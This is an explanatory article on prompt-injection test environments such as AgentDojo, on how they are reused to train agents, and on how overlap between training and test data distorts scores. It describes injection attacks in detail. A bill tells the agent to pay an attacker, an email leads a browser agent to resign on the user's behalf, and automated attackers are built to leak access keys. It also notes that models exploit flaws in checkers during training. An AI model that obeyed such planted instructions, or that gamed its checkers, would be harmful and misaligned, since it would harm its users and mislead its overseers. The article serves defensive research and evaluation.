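# Training AI agents on the prompt-injection tests used to evaluate them

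## Prompt-injection environments and what they measure

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in content an AI agent will read, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. An AI agent is a language model that can call programs, known as tools, to do things like read a file, send an email or make a bank transfer. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored as a text file. Along with the payee and the amount, the file contains a sentence telling the agent to send money to another account. If the agent complies, the user loses the money, even though the attacker never had the user's password or access to the bank's systems.

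Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of the file as one stretch of text, with no formal marking of which parts are instructions and which are data. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), a technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the attack as the latest form of an old security problem, in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The attack is also easy to repeat. In the September 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

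Researchers study prompt injection in injection environments, which are simulated settings where an agent can lose imaginary money. Developers first used these environments to test agents and now also use them to train agents, reusing the tools built for testing.

### The parts of an environment

The unpaid bill comes from AgentDojo, the standard example of an injection environment, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. The user task is what the user wants, in this case to pay the bill. The injection task is what the attacker wants, and one such task in AgentDojo's banking suite is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The agent has eleven banking tools, which give it access to the environment's state, a store of dummy files and account records that changes when the agent acts on it.

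Debenedetti and colleagues left placeholders in the data at points that an outsider could realistically control, such as the text of a bill or the body of an incoming email. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls needed to solve it, which the environment uses to put the attack in something the agent will open. An attack template, a fixed wording into which any injection task fits, then fills the placeholder. The success rate depends heavily on the template, so it describes how an agent responds to a particular attack. With the same injection tasks, the plainest template in the 2024 tests succeeded in under 4% of cases against GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, while one that posed as an important message from the user succeeded in about half.

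When the agent has finished, two short programs inspect the result. The first compares the account records before and after, along with the agent's final answer, to decide whether the agent paid the bill. The second checks whether the agent made the attacker's payment. Some earlier test suites used another language model to judge the outcome, but Debenedetti and colleagues rejected this because an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool the judge.

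These programs have to check who receives a transfer, because an agent would use the same tool to pay a bill and to rob the user. A program that only looked for a transfer would count every legitimate payment as a theft. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) builds this requirement into its test software, which also aborts any run in which the intended place for the attack does not exist. Otherwise, an agent that never saw the planted instruction would get credit for resisting it.

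*Render Before Reading* (2026) distinguishes two ways of counting successful attacks. The strict count requires the agent to complete the whole injection task with the right details, while the relaxed count also includes failed attempts at the harmful action. If an agent tries to pay the attacker but gets the account number wrong, only the relaxed count includes it. The two counts can differ widely. One AgentDojo injection task requires the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so the strict success rate was 0%.

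At release, AgentDojo had four suites: an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, travel booking, and banking. Together they held 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same suite gives 629 security cases (40 × 6 for the workspace, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking). Each pairing, with its tools, is one scenario. The designers made it easy to add new attacks and expected others to do so, because they did not want a static benchmark, one whose attacks are fixed in advance and never adapt to the agent under test.

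*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the report on a small model meant to run on personal devices, uses an environment derived from AgentDojo, with 97 user tasks, 35 malicious tasks and 949 scenarios. A second language model writes the attacks and revises each one that fails, up to six times. Grading still follows fixed rules.

### Three scores

AgentDojo reports three numbers, and *RAISED* (2026) still uses them to test a training method for resisting injections. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent carries out the injection task. Utility without attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no injection. Utility under attack is the share of attacked scenarios in which the agent completes the user task.

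The reason for having three is easiest to see with imaginary agents, each of which handles every bill the same way.

| What the agent does | Attack success rate | Utility without attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never does anything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pays ordinary bills, but gives up on meeting a planted instruction | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pays the bill and the attacker | 100% | 100% | 0% |
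| Pays the bill and ignores the planted instruction | 0% | 100% | 100% |

An agent that never does anything has an attack success rate of zero, which is a perfect score. So does an agent that abandons its task whenever it meets something suspicious. Because that second agent also scores perfectly when there is no attack, only utility under attack reveals its failure to finish tasks. The agent that pays both parties scores zero on utility under attack because Debenedetti and colleagues count a user task as solved under attack only if there are no harmful side effects. *RAISED* counts only whether the agent completed the original task, so the same agent would score 100% under its definition.

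Real systems score close to the top row. In the 2024 tests, Command R+ had an attack success rate of 0.95%, by far the lowest of the ten models. But it completed only 25.4% of user tasks without an attack, and its utility under attack was almost the same, at 25.1%. GPT-4o completed 69% of user tasks without an attack and carried out the attacker's task in 48% of scenarios. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that weak models often fail at the injected task even when they try to do it, so Command R+'s low attack success rate probably reflects, in part, its limited ability to complete tasks.

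Caution, like incompetence, can lower the attack success rate. The agents in *Render Before Reading* had an attack success rate of zero under their default instructions, but the transcripts showed that they often put off financial actions when the user had left the details vague. An agent that will not send money without further confirmation will not send it to an attacker either. The experimenters added an instruction to act more autonomously to remove some of that inaction from the measurement.

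Defences with the same attack success rate can also differ in utility. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), DeBERTa and PromptArmor each let through 7.5% of attacks on a set of newly generated cases, but the agent completed 40% of user tasks with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor. A third defence, CaMeL, had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5%, and a utility of 27.5%. All of these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a set of about forty cases, so the difference between 2.5% and 7.5% may be only two cases. The difference between 40% and 90% is much harder to attribute to chance.

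### Attempts and scenarios

So far the attacker has had one try at each scenario. A real attacker may be able to send a second bill, and a third, and because a language model's output is partly random, an attack that fails once may work on a later try. "Attack success rate" can therefore mean either the share of all attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

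These can be very far apart. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent of each other. The chance that *K* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 1% and the attacker makes *K* = 100 attempts, they all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker gets the money at least once with probability of about 63%. One developer could report that an agent resists 99% of attacks while another reports that attackers beat the same agent most of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing such figures to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. For this reason, the *Muse Glimmer* figures, which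 give the attacker up to six tries, are not comparable with AgentDojo's original single-attempt figures.

The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for a related attack, in which users try to persuade a model to break its own rules, and warns that the formula may not hold when targets differ in difficulty or when the attacker adapts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, adds that near-duplicate attempts produce a different curve from varied ones. An agent that recognizes one fake payment notice will probably recognize the same notice with the words rearranged. An adaptive attacker, who revises each attack after seeing how the last one failed, instead makes later attempts more dangerous than earlier ones.

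The same attempt-level success rate can give very different scenario-level rates, depending on how difficulty varies across scenarios. If 1% of attempts succeed across a hundred scenarios with a hundred attempts each, there are a hundred successes. The scenario-level rate, the share of scenarios with at least one success, is 1% if all the successes fall in one scenario and 100% if each scenario has exactly one.

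Published results suggest that successful attacks tend to cluster in a few scenarios. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes an attacker program that made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. With extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in around nine scenarios on average. Instead, all the successes came in one scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 succeeded.

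The September card reports a much higher rate for Claude Fable 5.1 without the detectors that Anthropic normally runs alongside it, with attacks succeeding in 9.26% of attempts across 40 coding scenarios. At that rate, 200 independent attempts per scenario should have produced many successes in every one, but attacks never succeeded in nine of the 40. CAISI saw the same pattern on a smaller scale with a 2024 Claude model and five injection tasks. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts at 57% would have raised it to almost 100%.

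Because of this clustering, one agent can look safer than another on one measure and less safe on the other. In the July card's computer-use test, attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.14% of attempts when it reasoned at length before acting and in 6.21% when it did not. But attacks succeeded at least once in 7 of the 14 scenarios with the reasoning and in 9 without it.

The relevant figure depends on the attacker. Someone who sends one fake bill to a million strangers cares about the success rate per attempt, while someone who targets one company and can keep sending bills cares whether any attempt will work. Even for the second attacker, a figure based on 200 attempts is pessimistic because, as Anthropic points out, real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact system they mean to attack, and every further attempt raises the risk of detection. Reports should therefore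 give the number of attempts alongside any scenario-level rate.

An attempt-level rate also needs a stated denominator. In a 2025 post on Claude Opus 4.5 and web browsing, Anthropic calculated the attack success rate only over attacks the model encountered. Including pages the agent never opened would have lowered the rate without making the agent any safer.

### From checking to training

An injection environment scores agents automatically and cheaply, which reinforcement learning requires. Running all 629 AgentDojo cases on GPT-4o cost about $35 in 2024, with no human grader. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a checker turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. This cycle typically repeats many thousands of times.

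In the bill example, the developer might reward the agent when the payee has the money and the attacker does not. Anthropic describes similar training in the same post. The company exposed Claude to injections embedded in simulated web content and rewarded the model for recognising the planted instructions and refusing to follow them, including those written to sound urgent or authoritative.

The algorithm strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward and has no access to the developer's intent. If the reward came only from the check on the attacker's account, the agent in the top row of the table, which never does anything, would receive the full reward. Adding the user-task check rules out that shortcut, but the agent is still learning to satisfy the same two programs that would normally measure how well it resists attack. This raises the question of what a checker's score means once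 a developer has used that checker to train the agent.

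## How a test becomes a training environment

Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public library of environments, calls agent tests and training environments "basically the same thing" because each consists of a set of tasks, software for running the agent, and scoring rules. To train on a test, a developer also needs a way to combine the results of the scoring rules into a single reward and an algorithm that adjusts the model based on that reward.

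He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, made this conversion with AgentDyn, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. They trained agents on its 560 pairs of user task and injection task, and kept AgentDojo for testing. Applied to the unpaid bill, the procedure goes like this:

1. Take a scenario in which one program checks whether the agent paid the bill and another checks whether it paid the attacker.
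2. Insert an attack into the text of the bill.
3. Let the agent attempt the task several times, starting each time from the same account records.
4. Run both programs after each attempt and combine their results into a reward.
5. Adjust the model so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, then go on to another scenario.

In the main version of this training, each adjustment uses six attempts at each of 12 tasks, or 14,400 attempts over 200 adjustments. A quarter of the tasks contain no attack, so the agent also practises ordinary work.

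### Combining the two checks

Let *U* be 1 if the agent completes the user task and 0 if it does not, and let *A* be 1 if the agent carries out the injection task and 0 if it does not. He and colleagues define the reward for an attacked run as

*r* = *U*(1 − *A*).

The reward is 1 if the agent pays the bill and does not pay the attacker, and 0 otherwise. On a task without an attack, the reward is *U*.

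Because the checks are multiplied, an agent that does nothing receives no reward. If the reward were the sum *U* + (1 − *A*), the same agent would receive half of the maximum because the attack did not succeed.

The product also does not distinguish between failures that need different corrections. He et al. point out that an agent that ignores the planted instruction but stops before finishing the user's task earns 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker.

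### Eight runs of one scenario

He and colleagues use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several runs of the same scenario with each other. Each run gets an advantage, a number that determines whether training makes the agent's behaviour in that run more likely or less likely. For run *i* it is

advantage*ᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *rᵢ* is the run's reward, *μ* is the mean reward of the group, and *σ* is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ.

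Suppose the agent is given the same doctored bill eight times. In two runs it pays the bill and ignores the planted instruction. In three it pays both the bill and the attacker, in two it pays only the attacker, and in one it gives up. The first two runs each get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the mean is 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, which gives a standard deviation of 0.433. Each successful run therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

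The algorithm then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produced in the two successful runs, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other six. The examples of correct behaviour come from the agent's own runs, so nobody has to write them out, but the agent has to succeed at least occasionally before it can improve.

The advantages change as the agent gets better:

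| Successful runs out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

When seven runs succeed, the lone failure has a large negative advantage, so training bears down on that one lapse. The whole group still has less influence than an evenly split one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove this for rewards that are either 0 or 1. If *k* of *G* runs succeed, the group's contribution to the update is

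*σ*(*s*₊ − *s*₋), with *σ* = √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*.

Here *s*₊ is the average change to the model's parameters that would make the successful runs more likely, and *s*₋ is the same average for the failed runs. Their difference gives the direction of the update, and *σ*, which is largest when half the runs succeed, scales it.

When all eight runs succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes how, in agents that use tools, a group with identical rewards contributes nothing to the update. A test that the agent always passes is therefore useless for GRPO training, though it can still confirm that the agent passes.

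A test that the agent nearly always passes is not much better. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* runs receive the same reward is

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*.

The chance that all eight runs in a group have the same outcome is under 1% for an agent that succeeds half the time, 43% for one that succeeds 90% of the time, and 92% for one that succeeds 99% of the time. Larger groups catch more of the rare failures, but a group of 64 takes eight times as much compute and, at 99% success, still has a 53% chance of containing no failure. Bay and Yearick estimate that in a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, the runs in 44% of groups of eight would all succeed or all fail.

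Adding made-up failures to a group of attempts that all succeeded can create a training signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates the size of this effect. With its version of the standard deviation, one made-up failure gives each of eight real successes an advantage of 0.33, and eight made-up failures raise that to 0.97. But according to the analysis, a larger advantage does not lead to better performance.

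Injection scenarios have a more natural remedy, because the developer can change the attack and leave everything else alone. A bill that the agent always handles safely becomes useful for training again if someone finds injected wording that fools the agent half the time. This is one reason developers who train agents in these environments keep looking for new attacks.

### Why developers reuse tests

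Tools, tasks and checkers are expensive, and the same ones work for testing and training. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that a replica website for training agents costs about $20,000, and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train and develop its ChatGPT Agent. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, heard figures of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack.

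The tasks cost extra. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly gave a range of $200 to $2,000 per task, including its checker, so commissioning AgentDojo's 97 user tasks at those rates would cost between about $19,000 and $194,000. Much of the effort goes into making the checker reliable, because a model in training will collect reward from any flaw it finds. One founder told them that fixing those flaws takes many rounds of work.

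Once the environment exists, adding more attacks takes little work. Debenedetti and colleagues pair each injection task with every user task in the same suite, so one new injection task in AgentDojo's banking suite produces 16 new scenarios. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, with shared tools for email, calendars, banking and files.

Computing costs are another reason to start from well-tested material. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the start-up Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing per task during reinforcement learning. A broken task can waste that money. Several interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Published benchmark scores already give a developer some idea of which tasks fall in that range.

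In one set of interviews, an employee of an environment company estimated that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Interviewees also said that developers use environments to collect successful runs, which they give to a model as examples to imitate.

### Demonstrations and preferences

Imitating examples is called supervised fine-tuning. It uses the same scenarios as reinforcement learning, but the developer supplies the correct behaviour in advance. He and colleagues produce these demonstrations without a human. They run the original model on the clean bill and keep the record if it pays correctly. Then they add the attack to the bill and train the model to take the same actions as before. In symbols, training minimises

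−Σ*ₜ* log *π*(*aₜ* | *H′ₜ*),

where *aₜ* is the recorded action at step *t*, *H′ₜ* is everything the agent has seen by then, including the attack, and *π* is the probability that the model assigns to the action. The sum is small when the model finds the recorded actions likely despite the attack.

Barber and Denain note that one good run is enough for a demonstration. Reinforcement learning needs several runs with different outcomes, so GRPO cannot use a scenario that the agent passes every time, but fine-tuning on demonstrations can. Such fine-tuning is also easier to set up. One founder said that laboratories behind the frontier tend to favour it because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to build.

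Preference training uses a pair of answers to the same attacked input, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the attacker. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, compare their own method with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains on such pairs. Call the good answer *y*⁺ and the bad one *y*⁻. Training increases the margin

log[*π*(*y*⁺) / *π*₀(*y*⁺)] − log[*π*(*y*⁻) / *π*₀(*y*⁻)],

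where *π* is the probability under the model in training and *π*₀ the probability under the original model. The margin grows when the good answer gains probability, relative to where it started, faster than the bad one does.

Peng and colleagues argue that scoring a whole answer at once, as both preference training and GRPO do, works badly when an agent pays both the bill and the attacker. That run is not a clearly good or bad example for preference training. Under *U*(1 − *A*), its reward is 0, so when other runs in the group succeed, GRPO makes the legitimate payment less likely along with the theft.

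Their alternative scores each token separately. The model in training answers the input that contains the attack, while a frozen copy of the original model receives the same input without it. Each token's advantage is its log probability under the frozen copy minus its log probability under the model in training. The payment to the real payee scores well because the copy would probably have made it too. The payment to the attacker scores badly because the clean bill gives the copy no reason to make it. The method needs a clean version of every input, which the developer has because they planted the attack.

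He et al. compared imitation with GRPO on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, supplied the training attacks. The attack success rate below is the share of 40 AgentDojo scenarios in which the most successful of three new attack methods worked. Two of those methods had around 250 attempts at each scenario. Utility without an attack is the share of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks that the model completed. Before training, it was 61.9% for Qwen3-4B and 40.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

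| Model | Source of training attacks | Attack success after GRPO | Attack success after imitation | Utility after GRPO | Utility after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 27.5% | 15.0% | 54.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 47.5% | 12.5% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.0% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.5% | 20.0% | 25.8% | 16.5% |

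In all four comparisons, imitation left the agent harder to attack but worse at ordinary tasks. Some of the apparent resistance may reflect an inability to carry out tasks, since the imitation-trained Llama completed only 15 or 16 of the 97 ordinary ones. He et al. suggest that utility falls because a demonstration gives the model no feedback when it strays from the recorded path, while reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the model's own actions. The attack figures come from a deliberately hard set of scenarios, in which simple attacks had already succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-4B. The smaller differences in attack success are only three or four scenarios out of 40.

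Peng and colleagues compared preference training, GRPO, and token-by-token scoring on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, with about 19,000 text examples. They trained a separate attacker against each version of the model and gave it ten tries at each of 1,024 test examples. The attacker succeeded at least once on 97.9% of examples with the undefended model, 94.0% after preference training, 61.2% after GRPO, and 9.0% after token-by-token scoring. AgentDojo utility without an attack was 92.8% for both the undefended model and the preference-trained one, 82.5% after GRPO, and 90.7% after token-by-token scoring.

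The experiment is a poor guide to how GRPO would perform with the product reward. On attacked examples, its GRPO reward depended only on whether the answer followed the injection. The reward did not include *U*, so the model could earn full reward without answering the user. Part of the lost utility may therefore come from the reward rather than from GRPO's scoring of whole answers.

### Turning ordinary tasks into attacks

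A company that trains agents can also start from its large stock of ordinary tasks, which already have tools and checks, and add attacks to them. The paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this to train GPT-Red, a model that writes prompt injections, and to harden its production model GPT-5.6 against them.

The system starts the agent on an ordinary task, such as researching a question or fixing a program, and interrupts it at a point where it receives outside content. GPT-Red, the attacker, gets a goal, such as making the agent post a secret access key to an outside address. It typically also gets the user's latest message and the original content that it may alter. It can test drafts on the agent and see the results before submitting a final attack. The system inserts that attack at the chosen place, resumes the agent from there, and checks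 whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the agent finished the original task. Wallace and colleagues train the attacker and the defending agents at the same time, which is known as self-play.

These are the places where the attacker can intervene:

| What the agent is doing | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|
| Searching the web or doing longer online research | The text of one website |
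| Using connected services such as Gmail or Google Calendar | One tool response, such as an email body or a calendar description |
| Calling tools defined by a software developer | One tool's output, where it contains content from outsiders |
| Writing code | Selected local files, or one tool response |
| Operating a computer from screenshots | A fixed region of a web page, such as an advertisement or a comment |
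| Searching the web or documents, with images in the results | One image, added to the results or put in place of an original |

Turning existing training tasks into attack environments scales better than building a benchmark by hand. Debenedetti and colleagues had to invent a bank, an office and a travel agency, and write tasks for each. Wallace and colleagues draw on the varied tasks that OpenAI already uses to train its models, and each new kind of ordinary task can become a new kind of attack environment. The agent also practises resisting prompt injections during the kinds of work it is already learning to do.

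Automatic insertion can give an attacker more access than a real outsider would have, and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning will use whatever access it has. If it could rewrite the search tool itself, for example, it might succeed every time, and the agent would train against attacks that will never occur. AgentDojo's designers solved this problem by choosing their placeholders carefully.

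Wallace and colleagues limit the attacker to a single tool response or a small set of unimportant files, such as market reports downloaded for a slide presentation. The attacker cannot modify privileged files such as AGENTS.md, where users leave standing instructions for coding agents. In some environments, the attack must also match the tool's usual output format or stay under a length limit. Fixed rules and language models screen the attacks, and invalid ones earn zero reward.

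A replacement image must also preserve the information that the agent needs to answer the user. This keeps the attack realistic and the run useful for training. If an attacker replaced a scanned bill with one that lacked the payee's account number, no agent could pay it. *U* would be 0 in all eight runs, and the group would provide no training signal under GRPO.

### From a successful attack to a training example

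OpenAI had already linked finding attacks to training in a product. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) covers the Atlas browser's agent, which can read pages, click and type on a user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker to find injections that work on this agent. The attacker sends each draft injection to a simulator, receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the draft several times before finalizing it. Seeing the agent's reasoning gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot.

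One of its discoveries was an email with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while doing the task, resigned on the user's behalf, and never wrote the reply.

At this point the email is a test result showing that one agent fails in one scenario. It also has everything a training example needs: a user task (write the out-of-office reply), an injection task (send the resignation), and wording that is known to work. He et al. store these three items whenever an attack succeeds against their original model. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer produced 4,282 such examples and PISmith 7,132. To train on one, a developer puts the wording back in its original place and runs the agent again, this time with a reward.

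OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against its best automated attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed. This fits how GRPO works, since an attack contributes nothing to training if it always fails and the agent always completes the user's task, and an attack that always succeeds contributes nothing until the agent resists it at least once. By the time OpenAI described the resignation email, it had already released a browser agent trained on recently discovered attacks to all Atlas users.

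OpenAI also uses the same discoveries to improve safeguards outside the model, including its monitoring and the safety instructions it places in the agent's context. When the company sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate it in the same loop. It still expects that prompt injection, like fraud, will probably never be fully solved.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI repeatedly ran each attack in a set from GPT-Red against a defending model and measured how often it succeeded. They then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and evaluated it on the stronger half. Both halves came from the same attacker working in the same environments.

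## How training and test material come to overlap

GPT-5.6 had not seen the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, but little else about the test was new to it. A low attack success rate on that half is evidence that the model learned to resist more than the attacks it trained on. It is much weaker evidence that the model would resist an attacker that uses different methods.

Contamination is overlap between training and test material that makes a test score misleading. With a quiz-style benchmark, this usually means that the questions and answers appear in the training data. An injection scenario has more parts, and a developer can change any one of them while keeping the rest. A test scenario that never appeared in training can therefore consist almost entirely of parts that did.

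### Levels of overlap

In each row of this table, training and test share the item on the left, while everything in the rows above it is new to the agent.

| What training and test share | What a good test score is still evidence of |
|---|---|
| The scenario and the attack in it | The agent still handles this bill safely, so later changes have not undone the training |
| The attack text, in a new scenario | The agent ignores this wording in places where it has not met it before |
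| The attack template, with a new injection task inserted | The agent resists this format even when the attacker wants something else |
| The strategy, such as posing as the bank, in new words | The agent has learned more than a fixed wording |
| The tasks, in new pairings and with a new strategy | The agent resists an unfamiliar kind of attack during familiar work |
| The tools, with new tasks | Resistance carries over to new jobs and new thefts in a familiar bank |
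| The attack generator, in a new domain | Resistance carries over to new kinds of work, against one attacker's habits |
| Only the checker | The agent resists unfamiliar attacks in unfamiliar settings, as far as this checker can detect harm |

Real tests rarely fit just one row of the table. When He and colleagues moved their agents from AgentDyn to AgentDojo, the agents faced new tasks but some familiar kinds of tools. *The Devil is in the Context* sorts benchmark items by user task, attack instruction and the route by which the attack reaches the agent, and warns that one benchmark does not establish coverage of the wider range of attacks. Readers learn little from the term "held out" unless the developer specifies which of these elements were excluded from training.

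A defence can look perfect or mediocre depending on the choice of level. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) tested a detector, a small model that labels prompts as malicious or harmless. Its training pool consisted of prompts built from shared templates. The detector scored 100% on a random tenth of the pool that Akhi had set aside, but about 70% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Akhi also built a test with new documents, new attack sentences, and three kinds of attack absent from training: encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. The detector scored 75.5% on that test, where labelling every prompt malicious would score 66%.

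New wording alone did little to reduce detection. The detector caught every instruction planted inside or after a quoted document, which were kinds of attack it had trained on, but only 18% of encoded attacks. Adding just 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on the subset Akhi used for this comparison. The detector did get better at catching those attacks, but the test no longer measures how well it handles kinds of attack it has never seen.

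A test can also be held out for one model but not another. ProtectAI v2, a published detector, scored 93.6% on Akhi's harder test without training on Akhi's data, and it caught all 300 encoded prompts. Akhi's explanation is that the detector's own training data probably covered more kinds of attack.

Overlap in attackers' goals gets less attention than overlap in wording. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) points out that a search for more effective instructions explores different ways to reach a chosen goal and does not show that an agent resists attacks with other goals. For example, an agent might learn never to pay a stranger but still follow an instruction to pay the right company the wrong amount, and testing it on reworded requests to pay a stranger would not reveal this.

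Training and test material can overlap through the attack generator when a developer uses the same attacking program for both, such as Shade from the security company Gray Swan. The individual attacks can all be new, but the program still tends to produce the same kinds of attacks.

Checkers are the hardest part to replace because they take a lot of work to build, which gives developers a strong reason to reuse a good one. If a banking checker inspects only completed transfers, it will miss an agent that schedules a payment to the attacker for next month. When the same checker is used for training and testing, training will not correct that behaviour and the test will not detect it. Peng and colleagues found a similar flaw in SEP, a benchmark of text tasks with planted instructions, whose official rule counts an attack as successful when the response contains a certain string. They judged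 the rule unreliable and used it only as a first filter. Attacks that passed the filter counted as successful only if two language models, each asked three times, judged them successful all six times.

### A clean split of the banking suite

AgentDojo's banking suite shows how easily overlap arises by accident. Pairing each of its 16 user tasks with each of its 9 injection tasks gives 144 pairs. A developer might randomly assign about 80% of these pairs to training and the rest to testing, which gives about 115 training pairs and 29 test pairs. No pair is in both sets, but the sets still overlap because different pairs share the same tasks.

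The tasks, however, are in both. Suppose the test contains the pair in which the user wants to pay a bill and the attacker wants as much money as possible. The bill-paying task also appears in eight other pairs, one for each of the other injection tasks. It is absent from training only if all eight went to the test set, which has a probability of

0.2⁸ = 0.00000256,

or roughly 3 in a million. On average, 6.4 of the eight are in the training set. The attacker's task appears in 15 other pairs, and an average of 12 of those are in the training set. A good score on this test suggests that the agent did not simply memorise pairs. It is not evidence about any user task or theft that the agent has never practised.

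To get that evidence, the developer has to hold out whole tasks. Holding out 4 user tasks and 2 injection tasks leaves 12 × 7 = 84 pairs for training and 4 × 2 = 8 pairs in which both tasks are new. The other 52 pairs combine a held-out task with a training task. Training on them would expose the held-out tasks, and adding them to the clean test would bring familiar tasks back into it, so they go unused. (The developer could still score them separately, to see whether new user tasks or new injection tasks cause more trouble.)

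Eight pairs make a very small test. Even if attacks failed on all eight, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 31% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit, assuming the pairs are independent). With 29 pairs and no successful attacks, the limit would be about 10%. The eight pairs are not really independent, because each of the two injection tasks appears in four of them.

Enlarging the clean test quickly reduces the training data. If the developer holds out a share *a* of the user tasks and a share *b* of the injection tasks, the clean test contains a share *ab* of all pairs, and training keeps (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). If the two shares are equal, each must be about 45% for the clean test to contain a fifth of the pairs, which leaves about 30% of the pairs for training.

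| Split | Training pairs | Test pairs with both tasks new | Unused pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80/20 | about 115 | almost certainly 0 | 0 |
| Hold out 4 user tasks and 2 injection tasks | 84 | 8 | 52 |
| Hold out 7 user tasks and 4 injection tasks | 45 | 28 | 71 |
| Hold out all of banking and train on the other three suites | 485 | 144 | 0 |

Holding out the whole banking suite leaves no material unused and makes the setting new to the agent as well. But the agent then gets no banking practice, which prepares it poorly for work in a bank. The result also depends on a single domain, which might be unusually easy or hard. A developer with a hundred suites could hold out ten and lose a much smaller share of the training domains. Even then, the attack template would be the same in training and test unless the developer changed that too.

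### Overlap through selection

A developer can make a test less reliable without training on any of its scenarios. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later chooses one. If the developer chooses based on test results, the chosen checkpoint's score is no longer a fair estimate of how it will do on new scenarios.

Suppose the developer trains on 500 of AgentDojo's 629 scenarios and keeps 129 for testing. There are 20 checkpoints, all equally good, with a true attack success rate of 10%. Their measured rates will differ by chance, with a standard error of

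√(0.1 × 0.9 / 129) ≈ 2.6 percentage points.

The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean. The best-looking checkpoint will therefore show an attack success rate of about 5%, even though its true rate is 10%, the same as the other 19. On fresh scenarios, its rate would go back to 10%.

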